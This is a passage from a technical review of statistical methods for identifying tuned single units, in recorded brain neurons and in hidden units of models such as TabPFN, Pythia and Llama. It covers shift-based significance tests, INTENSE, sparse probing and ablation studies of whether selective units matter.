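In a circular shift, data moved past the end of the recording reappear at the beginning. This uses all the data but creates a sudden jump where the end meets the beginning. Harris found that circular shifts gave many more false positives than linear ones, because the jump makes shifted data predict behaviour less well and so makes real data look better than they should. Small shifts can make real data look worse than they should, because they leave slow signals almost aligned. Geirnaert and colleagues also note that neighbouring shifts give nearly the same answer.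 For a feature of speech that stays correlated with itself for about 2.5 seconds, 100 independent shifts need more than four minutes of data.

Harris's linear shift avoids the jump by discarding the ends. It compares the central stretch of behaviour with neural activity from the same time and from up to N steps earlier or later. With N = 19 there are 39 alignments, and the test reports a relationship at the 5% level only if the true alignment is the best. It detected a real relationship in 100% of simulations with block behaviour and 89% with continuous behaviour. The guarantee against false positives requires one of the series to be stationary, meaning its statistics don't depend on how long the session has been running. This assumption fails when animals tire towards the end of every session.

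Two other methods need no such assumption. If the experimenter generated the variable at random, as with a sequence of gratings, researchers can generate new sequences by the same rules and compare their scores with the real sequence's score. Harris calls these new sequences pseudosessions and found this method the most reliable. For behaviour that the experimenter doesn't control, researchers can pair the activity from each session with behaviour from other sessions. Harris advises using at least five sessions, because five sessions can be rearranged in 120 ways.

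### How INTENSE tests a pair

The method of Pospelov and colleagues, INTENSE, is a complete search for recorded neurons. They applied it to 64 ten-minute sessions of mice exploring a box with objects in it, and tested each neuron against 17 variables, such as position, speed, head direction, rearing and contact with each object. Counting each neuron once per session gives 30,105 neurons and about 510,000 pairs. For each pair, the method works as follows:

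1. Compute the Gaussian copula score at delays from −2 to +2 seconds, and keep the delay with the highest score.
2. Shift the behaviour circularly by 100 random amounts, and drop the pair unless its real score beats all 100 shifted scores.
3. Repeat with every possible shift, around 2,400 or 3,600 depending on the frame rate, but replace any that fall within 10 seconds of the chosen delay. Drop the pair if more than four shifted scores reach the real one.
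4. Fit a smooth curve to the shifted scores (a gamma distribution, with an allowance for scores of exactly zero), and require p < 0.001.
5. Require the real score to exceed the average shifted score by more than 0.04 bits.
6. Drop the pair if the neuron is less active during the behaviour or at higher values of the variable. This step doesn't apply to position or direction.

The delays are necessary because the calcium indicator takes one to two seconds to fade, so the fluorescence lags behind the neuron's firing. A neuron may also fire before a movement that it helps to prepare. In 90% of the pairs that passed, the best delay was near zero or placed activity after behaviour, as expected from the indicator's lag.

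A Fourier transform gives the correlation at every circular shift in one calculation, which made the test 130 to 220 times faster.

Choosing the best of 17 or 25 delays gives each pair many chances to score well by luck. The shifted scores don't get the same advantage, because INTENSE doesn't repeat the delay search for each shift. Pospelov and colleagues measured the effect by running the whole procedure on data in which no real relationship was possible. The table gives the number of false pairs per 1,000 tested, where a threshold of p < 0.001 should give one:

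| Data | Delay fixed at zero | With delay search | With delay search and the 0.04-bit minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour shifted by 25–75% of the session | 1.4 | 5.1 | 0.45 |
| Activity from one mouse, behaviour from another | 1.8 | 6.4 | 0.60 |
| Simulated neurons with no tuning | 0.8 | 3.4 | 0.06 |

Swapping behaviour between two mice is the most convincing of these checks, because it doesn't rely on circular shifts and keeps any trends that the mice share. Without a delay search, it gave 1.8 false pairs per 1,000, not far above the intended rate. Circular shifts therefore worked much better here than in Harris's simulations, probably because most of these behaviours change within seconds, whereas his signals drifted over the whole session.

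The delay search made false pairs three to four times as common, but the 0.04-bit minimum removed more false pairs than the search added. Repeating the delay search for every shift would be more principled, since the right minimum depends on the data.

Pospelov and colleagues chose not to correct for the number of tests. A correction would make the same neuron pass in a session with few neurons and fail in a session with many. They estimate that 2–3% of the 9,598 accepted pairs are false, which seems acceptable for a list of candidates. These pairs involved 25.8% of the neurons.

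### Separating mixed selectivity from inherited selectivity

About a fifth of the selective neurons appeared selective for two or more variables. Some of these probably respond to only one variable and appear selective for the others because those are correlated with it.

Conditional mutual information helps to separate the two cases. I(A;X|Y) is the information that activity A provides about variable X when we already know variable Y. Unit A from the previous section is on in 80% of running windows and 20% of still ones, and carries 0.278 bits about running. If the pupil is wide in 90% of running windows and 10% of still ones, the unit also carries 0.173 bits about pupil size. Once we know whether the animal is running, the unit carries zero further bits about pupil size. But when we know pupil size, it still carries 0.105 bits about running, or 38% of the original. The unit's selectivity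 for pupil size is therefore inherited from its selectivity for running.

INTENSE goes through each pair of variables for which a neuron is selective and applies the first of these steps that fits:

1. Fixed priority rules settle variables that nearly duplicate each other. Running takes precedence over speed, body direction over head direction, and freezing over resting.
2. If a neuron is selective for both position and a zone, such as a corner, the two merge into one label if the neuron's preferred place lies in that zone. Otherwise only position remains.
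3. If the two variables are not significantly related in that session, both remain.
4. If they are related, the method compares the conditional information. When the two variables carry overlapping information, it removes a variable that keeps less than 10% of its information once the other is known, provided that the other keeps at least 10%. If both fall below 10%, the one with the lower score goes.

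This reduced the number of neurons with mixed selectivity by 41%, from 1,480 to 868. Most of the reduction came from the priority rules and the zone criterion, which the researchers had set in advance. Only 260 pairs of variables reached the last step, and both variables survived in 92.7% of them. The reduction therefore mostly reflects judgements about which labels are duplicates. These judgements are sensible, but a researcher who gave speed priority over running would get a different list of speed neurons from the same data.

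Pospelov and colleagues also checked how often neurons that respond to only one variable still appear to have mixed selectivity after the procedure. Using the real recordings of behaviour, they simulated neurons that each responded to a single variable and carried as much information about it as the real neurons did. About 4.5% of the simulated neurons would end up with two or more labels, compared with 11.2% of the real selective neurons. Some mixed selectivity is therefore genuine, but correlated behaviour could explain up to two fifths of the cases that remain after the procedure. The procedure also can't account for unmeasured variables, and it can miss relationships that unfold over several seconds, such as the one between the direction a mouse faces and the place it reaches.

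### How well INTENSE finds known tuning

The researchers simulated 500 calcium signals and 20 behavioural variables, with each signal linked to exactly one variable, so that 5% of all pairs were real. Tests that treated the time points as independent found most of the real pairs, but only 6–13% of their detections were correct, barely better than guessing. With strong and reliable signals, 99% of INTENSE's detections were correct for continuous variables and 92% for on-off ones. For continuous variables, INTENSE also found more than twice as many real pairs as correlation with the same shifts. For on-off variables, comparing a neuron's average activity in the two states worked as well as INTENSE's mutual information.

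The correct answer isn't known for real data, so results can only be compared with those of other methods. A standard method also identified 60% of the place cells that INTENSE found in the mouse recordings, and 94% of the 100 most significant ones. The two methods disagree mainly about weakly tuned cells.

Pospelov and colleagues also tested INTENSE on recordings from another laboratory, which had already labelled cells in the entorhinal cortex, a region involved in navigation. INTENSE recovered 77% of the labelled head-direction cells, compared with 29% for a generalised linear model, which predicts a neuron's activity from all the variables together. The comparison isn't entirely even, because only INTENSE searched over delays, and the researchers dropped the 0.04-bit minimum. They also compared the methods on simulated neurons with mixed selectivity, setting both to the same false-positive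 rate and fixing the delay at zero. INTENSE still had the higher F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real pairs found, at 0.76 compared with 0.48 for the linear model.

### From recorded neurons to hidden units

INTENSE needs only a time series for each neuron and each variable, so it can run on hidden units without code changes. The time shifts are just as necessary for hidden units, because their activity will change slowly if the network's input is slowly changing brain activity. The procedure for correlated variables also applies, since the animal's behaviour is the same whether one studies recorded neurons or hidden units.

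Some of the choices would need to change for hidden units. Dropping those that are less active during a behaviour makes little sense, because a negative outgoing weight can make a fall in activity as influential as a rise. Delays also have a different meaning, because a network that takes in a whole window of brain activity at once can combine early and late parts of it. A hidden unit may seem to anticipate a movement only because it has access to activity from after the movement began.

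Recorded cells differ between animals, so Harris's method of swapping behaviour between sessions can show that a population is related to behaviour, but usually not which cells are. A hidden unit in the shared part of a neural foundation model, however, is the same unit in every session and every animal. We can therefore score it separately in, say, 50 sessions and test whether it tracks behaviour from the same session better than behaviour from other sessions. This test is close to Harris's definition of a real relationship, and it would be a better default for hidden units than circular shifts within a session.

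Statistical significance is also less informative for a hidden unit. If the input contains information about running, nearly every unit computed from it will contain a little of that information, even in a network with random weights, so with enough data almost every unit would pass a test against chance. The size of the score then matters more than its p-value, and an untrained copy of the network is a more useful comparison than shifted data.

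### The search in TabPFN

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* describes a search of hidden units in TabPFN, a different kind of foundation model that is pretrained to make predictions from tables. The researchers gave it records of emergency department patients and had it predict four outcomes: death in hospital, transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, either of these, and admission to hospital. They searched 192 units in each of 12 layers, or 2,304 in total, and the variables were diagnostic codes, from broad categories to specific diseases.

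For each diagnosis, the researchers ranked all the units by mutual information. If a fraction q of the units scored at least as high as a given unit, that unit's surprisal is

surprisal = −ln q

The top unit has q = 1/2,304 and a surprisal of 7.74, while a unit in the middle of the ranking has a surprisal of 0.69. A unit's selectivity for a diagnosis is its surprisal for that diagnosis divided by the sum of its surprisals for all the diagnoses.

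Surprisal depends only on a unit's rank, so the top-ranked unit for every diagnosis receives a surprisal of 7.74, even if the activity is pure noise. Evidence for tuning therefore has to come from selectivity, which is high only if a unit ranks near the top for one diagnosis and low for the others.

If the ranks were random and independent, the probability of a selectivity of at least s with C diagnoses would be (1 − s)^(C − 1). The researchers take the smaller of this probability and q, and multiply it by 2NC, where N is the number of units, to correct for testing each unit-diagnosis pair twice. Since q is at least 1/N, multiplying it by 2NC always gives more than 1, so surprisal can never make a pair significant. They acknowledge that selectivity effectively decides the result. With 20 diagnoses, a selectivity of 0.5 gives a corrected p-value of 0.18, and 0.6 gives 0.003.

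For each task, the researchers reported the pair with the best balance of surprisal and selectivity. The ranks below follow from the surprisals:

| Task | Diagnosis | Rank among 2,304 units | Selectivity | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care within 12 hours | Congenital malformations | 5th | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Admission to hospital | Transport accidents | 7th | 0.62 | 0.006 |
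| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 7th | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Death or intensive care | Transport accidents | 1st | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The best pair was significant in two of the four tasks. Even at the highest selectivity, 0.73, other diagnoses accounted for more than a quarter of the unit's total surprisal, so the researchers concluded that they had not found a "grandmother cell", a unit that responds almost exclusively to one concept.

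The p-values depend on two independence assumptions, both of which the paper lists as limitations. The formula treats the scores of different units as independent, although units in the same layer share their inputs. It also treats a unit's surprisals for different diagnoses as independent, although some diagnoses are subcategories of others and many occur together. It is hard to tell whether these violations make the p-values too small or too large. If a unit that ranks highly for one diagnosis also tends to rank highly for related ones, its selectivity will be lower than it would be under independence, making the p-values too large and the test conservative. But scarce data for some diagnoses could distort the ranks in other ways.

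The researchers also did not ablate any of these units, so the search does not show whether TabPFN uses them. They suggest that the unit for transport accidents may combine signs of a chest injury, such as low blood oxygen, but they did not remove it to see whether predictions of admission changed.

### What ConceptTracer changed

In ConceptTracer, Knauer and colleagues replaced the rank-based surprisal with normalised mutual information, so a unit must now have a high score, not just a higher score than other units. They also replaced the formula for p-values with a permutation test that shuffles whole sets of diagnoses between patients, which preserves the relationships between diagnoses. A max-statistic correction then accounts for the number of pairs tested. The test no longer assumes that units or diagnoses are independent, which removes the main statistical weakness of the earlier search.

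It assumes that the patients are interchangeable, which is reasonable for a table of patients, although some visited more than once. The same assumption would be wrong for consecutive time windows of a brain recording, where one would have to shift all the behavioural variables together in time or swap them between sessions.

Knauer and colleagues applied the new test to a later, 24-layer version of TabPFN, using diagnoses with at least 100 cases. Less than 1% of units were significantly selective. The best pairs now involved diagnoses such as cancers, depressive episodes and heart failure, but not transport accidents or congenital malformations. Since the model, the measures and the list of diagnoses all changed, we can't tell which change was responsible, but which unit ranks "best" clearly depends on more than the data. ConceptTracer didn't include any ablations either.

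### Sparse probing

The searches so far score one unit at a time. Sparse probing looks for a small group of units that together predict a variable. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) developed it for language models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, and searched seven models for more than 100 features of text, such as whether a passage is in French or a word is a verb. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that can use at most k units. With k = 1 it identifies the best single unit, and increasing k shows whether the information is concentrated in a few units or spread across many.

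Trying every group is impossible, since 10,000 units contain more than 160 billion groups of three. The usual shortcut is to rank the units by some criterion, keep the top k and train a new classifier on those. Gurnee and colleagues compared several criteria by their average F1 score on held-out text:

| Criterion | F1 with 1 unit | F1 with 8 units | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
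| Difference in mean activity | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic (difference in means relative to spread) | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Size of weights in a probe with an L1 penalty | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The L1 penalty makes most of a probe's weights exactly zero. A later search for units that predict hallucinations in language models also uses a sparse classifier. Optimal sparse probing searches for the provably best group of units, but it often reached its one-minute time limit.

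For a single unit, the difference in means did as well as mutual information and was about 100 times faster. With eight units, the two methods that evaluate units jointly did best, probably because ranking units individually tends to select several that carry the same information.

This comparison is weaker evidence against mutual information than it seems, because Gurnee and colleagues first kept only the 1,024 units in each layer with the largest difference in means. A unit that is active only at medium speed, or its equivalent in text, has similar means in both classes, so this step could have removed it before its mutual information was computed. A linear classifier on that unit would also have done badly. The comparison shows that mutual information adds little for yes-or-no features that change a unit's average activity, but it doesn't provide much evidence about running speed or direction.

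The choice of counterexamples also affects which units a probe finds. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of searching for a "politician" unit. The probe may find a unit for people in general if the comparison text is random words, or a unit for anything political if the comparison text is other people's names. Similarly, if a mouse runs only when a grating is on the screen, a search for running units may return units that respond to the grating.

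Sparse probing and mutual information can also select different units from the same network. When Knauer and colleagues ran sparse probes on TabPFN, the probes missed the most selective units. This is not surprising, because sparse probing selects units that predict a diagnosis well, even if they also respond to other diagnoses.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether their language models used some of the units. They ablated single units that tracked facts about people, such as their occupation or whether they were alive, and measured how well the model could still classify people by those facts. The ablations had very little effect. They suggest that either the model had already computed the fact in an earlier layer or other units carried the same information.

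## The view that single units carry meaning

On this view, some units each stand for something recognisable, and the network relies on them for that reason. If so, ranking the units of a neural foundation model by tuning is a sensible way to learn how the model works. The evidence became much stronger in 2026, although most of the experiments that removed units used language models.

The idea comes from neuroscience. In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues reported a cell in the human brain that responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston across different viewpoints and contexts. In 2017, Radford and colleagues found a comparable unit in a language model, a "sentiment neuron" whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. A single such unit could be a fluke, so the view needs evidence that these units are common and that networks use them.

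### Recorded neurons that words can describe

If single neurons carry meaning, a short description should be enough to predict what excites them. *Letting the neural code speak* reports a test of this in macaques, with 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 205 in V4, a middle stage of visual processing. For each neuron, the researchers took four steps:

1. They ran 1.2 million photographs through a digital twin of the neuron and kept the 15 with the highest predicted responses and the 15 with the lowest.
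2. They had a vision-language model caption these photographs in detail and then summarise, from the captions alone, what excites the neuron and what suppresses it.
3. They had an image generator make new pictures from the summary.
4. They rotated, resized and shifted the new pictures to suit the neuron, and used the digital twin to predict its responses.

The table shows the share of neurons for which the best new picture produced an extreme response, compared with random photographs that went through the same adjustments:

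| Area | Predicted response, relative to natural photographs | Pictures made from the description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | In the top 5% | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4 | In the bottom 5% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1 | In the top 5% | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1 | In the bottom 5% | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The figures for the bottom 5% leave out neurons that are silent for most images, because little can suppress them further.

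One V4 neuron preferred round, glossy shapes with a bright highlight, much like an eye. The V1 descriptions mostly mentioned the orientation of edges and the fineness of patterns. Physiologists have known about this tuning for decades, but the researchers had not told the language model to look for it, so its appearance in the descriptions is a useful check on the method. Descriptions worked less well for what suppresses V1 neurons, perhaps because language is too coarse for exact angles and stripe widths, or because the images that fail to excite a V1 neuron are too varied for one description to cover.

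The activity of many of these neurons rises above its resting level for one kind of feature and falls below it for another. Searching only for the features that excite such a neuron therefore misses half of its tuning.

These success rates apply only to neurons whose responses the digital twin predicted well, which were 84% of those recorded in V1 and 52% in V4. The descriptions of what excites a neuron worked for about half of all the recorded V4 neurons. The researchers tested the pictures only on the digital twin, not on monkeys. The models had all learned from similar photographs, so their outputs might agree for reasons unrelated to the neuron. Random photographs share that bias and still did much worse, so the bias can't explain the whole difference. A stricter comparison would use pictures made from another neuron's description, to test whether each description is specific to its own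 neuron.

The results make it more plausible that single neurons have describable tuning, but they don't show what the rest of the brain does with a neuron's signal.

### Hidden units that recur in separately trained networks

Most hidden units in large models are hard to interpret. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for interpretable ones without deciding in advance what they should represent. If two independently trained networks both develop a unit with the same pattern of activity, the unit probably reflects something in the data rather than an accident of training. The researchers call such units Rosetta Neurons.

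To find them, the researchers ran the same text or images through two networks and recorded the units in the MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately. For language models, they used about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They computed the correlation between every unit in one network and every unit in the other, and kept a pair only if each unit was the other's best match.

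This rule sets no minimum correlation, so some pairs could match by chance. When the researchers scrambled the order of the inputs for one network, they found only about 20 to 100 matches, compared with thousands for the unscrambled data. Untrained networks also produced few matches.

The number of Rosetta Neurons grew in proportion to the total number of units raised to a power of about 0.5 to 0.7. This held for language models with 100 million to 30 billion parameters and for vision models with 80 million to 5 billion. At an exponent of 0.6, a network with ten times as many units has four times as many Rosetta Neurons, so their share of all units falls by 60%. The researchers also compared pairs of Pythia language models that differed only in their random seed. About 17% of units matched between the smallest models, but only 5% matched between models with 32 times as many units.

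Rosetta Neurons became more selective as their share shrank. In language models, the researchers measured how strongly each unit's outgoing weights favour a small set of tokens over the rest of the vocabulary. The average rose with model size for Rosetta Neurons and stayed near zero for other units. In vision models, they had GPT-5.4 judge whether a single visual feature explained all 20 images that most activated each unit. The fraction of units that passed rose with model size among Rosetta Neurons and fell among the others. The weight-based measure describes a unit's effect on the output rather than its tuning, but a measure based on the units' own activity showed the same trend.

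The most impressive example is a unit for JavaScript in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers ranked functions in six programming languages by the unit's average activity and kept the highest-ranked ones until they had as much code as the collection's JavaScript section. This selection had an F1 score of 0.98, the same as when they prompted the whole model to name the language. Another unit in the same layer also seemed to respond to JavaScript but had no match in the other network, and it scored only 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for random choice. The example shows how much a single unit can encode, but comparing one unit of each kind can't establish that Rosetta Neurons are generally better detectors.

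### Why larger networks might have purer units

Dravid and colleagues explain these trends with a model of how limited capacity might be divided among features. Features have ranks, with r = 1 for the one most useful for prediction, and usefulness falls in proportion to r^(−β), where β is greater than 1. Each feature also has an isolation score s. In the unit that represents the feature most cleanly, s is the variance in activity due to that feature divided by the variance due to everything else. The best allocation maximises

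Σ r^(−β) log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

where N is the number of units and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a blurred feature clearer helps more than purifying one that is already clear. The solution is

s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for r < r₀, and 0 for all other features

where the cutoff r₀ grows approximately as N^(1/β).

Suppose β is 2 and r₀ is 100. The feature ranked 50th has an isolation of 3, while features ranked beyond 100 have no unit of their own and exist only in mixtures. If a feature needs an isolation above 1 to produce a match between networks, the first 70 features qualify. With four times as many units, r₀ rises to about 200, about 140 features qualify, and the isolation of the 50th feature rises to about 15. The number of Rosetta Neurons doubles and they become purer, but they make up half as large a share of the network.

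Purity also makes units easier to match. If the rest of each unit's activity is unrelated between the two networks, the two units for a feature with isolation s have a correlation of s/(1 + s). This is 0.75 at an isolation of 3 and 0.94 at 15.

The observed exponents correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2, but they are only weak evidence for the model because β is a free parameter. The rise in selectivity is a better test because the model predicts it for any β above 1. The model also implies that most features never get a unit of their own, however large the network becomes, which limits what supporters of single units can claim.

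If Rosetta Neurons hold the most useful features, removing them should harm the model more than removing other units. Dravid and colleagues tested this in Pythia-160M by setting all 2,672 Rosetta Neurons among its 36,864 MLP units to zero. For comparison, they removed five random samples of 2,672 other units, each with the same distribution across layers. Removing the Rosetta Neurons made the model much worse at predicting text than removing the others did.

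This result is encouraging for tuning-based searches because the researchers chose the units from their activity alone, without estimating their effect on the output. However, they did not choose them for tuning to any particular variable, and they removed them all at once in one small model. They also matched the comparison units to the Rosetta Neurons only by layer. If the activations of Rosetta Neurons are typically further from zero, setting them to zero disturbs the network more, whatever they encode. Fixing both groups at their mean activations would help to rule this out.

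### Units that serve one kind of task

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that particular units have particular roles. The study covers six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, tested on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. These abilities depend on different brain networks in humans.

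Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The researchers scored each unit by

attribution = (z_original − z_alternative) × g

where z is the unit's activity for each prompt, and g is the gradient, which measures how much a small increase in the unit's activity would favour the correct answer over the alternative. The product estimates how much the model's preference would change if the unit took its value from the other prompt.

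For each task, Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1% of units with positive scores, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 units depending on the model. On average, two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of their combined top units, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

Attribution is only an estimate, so the researchers also intervened. While a model worked on one task, they took the top units for a different task and replaced their activity with the values from the alternative prompt. The table shows the average loss of accuracy:

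| Domain of the top units | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Setting the units to zero or to their means gave similar results. The pattern does not seem to come from shared vocabulary, such as words for objects in physical tasks and words for feelings in social tasks. GPT-2, an older model that handles such words but can't do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning.

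The domain labels may still be too broad. Five of the eight language tasks test grammatical agreement, so many of the "language" units may be better described as agreement units.

Han and colleagues chose these units by attribution rather than tuning, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose one unit's activity differs by 4 between the singular and plural prompts and its gradient is 0.01, giving an attribution of 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. A more weakly tuned unit, whose activity differs by only 0.5 but whose gradient is 0.4, has an attribution of 0.2. The researchers point out that many units may respond differently to "key" and "keys" without affecting the choice of verb.

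The study therefore shows that a tiny share of units can matter for one kind of task and hardly at all for others, so there are such units to search for. It doesn't show that ranking units by tuning would find them. A unit that isn't tuned to the difference between the prompts has an attribution of zero, so a high score requires some tuning, but tuning doesn't guarantee a high score.

AlKhamissi and colleagues came closer to testing a tuning-based search in 2025. Han and colleagues report that AlKhamissi's team chose units in language models by comparing activity between two conditions, as neuroscientists do to locate language areas in the brain. The language-selective units played a causal role in language tasks, but results for reasoning were mixed. A more direct test would rank the same units by tuning and by attribution, remove equal numbers from the top of each list, and compare how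 much performance drops.

In a neural foundation model that predicts brain activity from video, a suitable pair could be two videos of the same grating drifting in different directions. Pairs are harder to construct for a model that decodes behaviour, because its input is recorded brain activity. Researchers can compare two recordings in which a mouse ran at different speeds, but much else will differ between them.

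### Small groups that recur across prompts

Han and colleagues chose their tasks in advance, while Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) started from the units in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They gave 10 million prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and for each prompt found the five units in each layer with the highest attribution. They then linked units that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the linked units into communities.

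A community had to pass two main tests on new prompts. Removing it had to change the model's predictions substantially, and keeping it while removing nearly all the other MLP units in the same layers had to leave the predictions almost unchanged.

One community consists of six units in six layers that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", the model's top prediction had an average probability of 0.57, and removing the six units changed this probability by 0.42 on average. When the researchers instead kept only these six of the 86,016 MLP units in those layers, plus four that rank highly across many kinds of prompt, the probability changed by only 0.08.

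No single one of the six units is necessary. With the other MLP units in their layers still removed, the researchers used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far the model's predictions moved from the originals. The divergence was 0.06 with all six units present and 4.56 with none. Removing any one of them left it between 0.06 and 0.07, but removing a particular group of three raised it to 2.20. Anyone who ablated these units one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Such redundancy could also explain why Gurnee and colleagues saw so little effect when they ablated single units that tracked facts about people.

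Other communities depend on a single member. In a community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one unit raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Communities of up to 128 units explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Of the communities that the researchers classified, 42% involved common phrases and another 20% suppressed particular tokens. The unexplained prompts may involve too many units, or the method may have missed the relevant groups, partly because it examines only the last position in each prompt. So far, the evidence for small groups of meaningful units is strongest for frequent operations with clear-cut answers. A network may not handle a graded quantity such as running speed in the same way.

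### Whether the same units matter every time

If units have stable roles, the same ones should matter each time a model performs a task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested this on six tasks in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, Li and Subramani selected the 10% of MLP units with the highest attribution. They called a unit shared if it was selected for at least half of the examples. Shared units made up a median of 3.9% of the units selected for any one example. Almost no units were selected for 85% of the examples.

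The researchers repeated the analysis with larger components, namely whole MLP blocks and attention heads, which move information between positions. These were consistent, with shared components making up 88.6% of those selected for an example, but they were not specific to the task. Removing a task's own components reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing those of another task. The difference was 29.4 points for single units, which were specific but not consistent.

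The 3.9% figure depends on how many units the researchers selected, so it may be weaker evidence against the view that single units have stable meanings than it first appears. Ten percent of the MLP units in these models is about 23,000 to 35,000 units, and 3.9% of those is about 900 to 1,400 shared units in a typical example. Since each shared unit appears in at least half of the examples, the full shared set has about 900 to 2,700 units. If the selection were random, almost no unit would appear in half of 1,000 examples.

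Han and colleagues removed sets of a similar size. They also summed each unit's attribution over all the examples of a task, which favours units that matter repeatedly. The two studies are therefore compatible if each task has about a thousand units that matter fairly consistently and many more that matter only for some examples.

The studies agree less on whether related tasks share units. Li and Subramani found almost no overlap except between two sets of questions from the same benchmark. Even addition and Boolean logic, which Han and colleagues would both class as formal reasoning, shared few units. This may be because the models were smaller. Removing the Boolean logic units also had little effect on that task, so they may not be the units the models use for it.

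Li and Subramani also found that removing the shared units left accuracy unchanged in a task that requires working out which of two people in a sentence received something. Two methods of estimating attribution produced lists of units for the same task that overlapped by only 16% on average. High-attribution units are therefore only candidates until someone removes them and measures the effect.

A tuning-based search can't detect this kind of inconsistency. A unit may follow running speed throughout a session while the model's output depends on the unit only some of the time, because its effect can depend on other units' activity. To check this, researchers could compute the unit's attribution separately for each time window and count how often it ranks near the top.

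## The view that selectivity is a poor guide to importance

On this view, ranking units by tuning is a bad way to find the ones a network relies on, because strongly tuned units are often dispensable and untuned ones are sometimes essential. The view comes from experiments on image classifiers, where tuning means selectivity for the class of the image. Later studies extended it to variables that neuroscientists care about, such as an animal's position. Much of the dispute is about how to measure importance.

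### Ablating selective units in image networks

Morcos and colleagues first asked why some networks generalise to new images while others only memorise their training data. They randomised the labels of some training images, so that a network could learn them only by memorising, and then ablated more and more units by setting them to zero. Networks that had to memorise lost accuracy after fewer units were ablated. Among 200 networks trained on correct labels, the five that generalised best also withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. If good networks depend little on any one unit, the selective units that researchers often highlight may not matter much either.

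To test this, Morcos and colleagues used three networks: a small fully connected one for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), an 11-layer convolutional one for small photographs (CIFAR-10) and a 50-layer convolutional one for a much larger collection of photographs (ImageNet). In the convolutional networks, a unit means a whole feature map, which is the output of one filter applied at every position in the image. The researchers computed each unit's selectivity index for the image classes, set the unit to zero, and measured how much the network's loss on test images rose.

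They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings agree perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones. Mutual information also predicted importance poorly, although the two seemed somewhat related in the earliest and latest layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

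Engineers who shrink networks have found that the total size of a filter's weights predicts the damage from removing it. Morcos and colleagues found that this total was unrelated to selectivity in the ImageNet network and negatively related to it in the CIFAR-10 network. They suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful. However, they tested selectivity only for classes, and warned that the result might not hold for simpler features. Most variables in models of brain data, such as running speed or the direction of a grating, are closer to these simpler features.

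### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit that it has learned to work with. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, asked instead whether a network needs to learn selective units at all. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity index

The mean is taken first over the units in each layer and then over the layers, leaving out the output layer, which has to be selective. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The table shows what the penalty did:

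| Network and dataset | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | cut 1.6-fold, from 0.35 to 0.22 | rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | cut 3-fold, to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | cut about 2.5-fold | no change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | cut about 20-fold | fell by about 2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | cut 5-fold | fell by 0.5% |
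| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | cut 10-fold | fell by about 1% |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy. In ResNet18, accuracy fell significantly at even the weakest reward and was down to about 25% at α = 5. Most units were still active for at least 80% of images when the drop appeared, so they had not become selective by falling silent for almost every image.

A network could avoid the penalty by spreading each class's signal over several units, so that no single unit is selective but a weighted sum of them is. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the weighted sums with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the network had not simply shifted its selectivity from single units to weighted sums. But the maximum stayed above the selectivity of single units throughout, and it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers.

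These experiments are good evidence that a network can classify images without very selective units. They are weaker evidence about an ordinary network, which may rely on its selective units even if a differently trained network doesn't need them. Units with a low selectivity index can also be informative, since the earlier results on batch normalisation showed that the index can fall while mutual information rises. A search by mutual information might still find useful units in a network that the penalty had made unselective.

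### Selective units early in training

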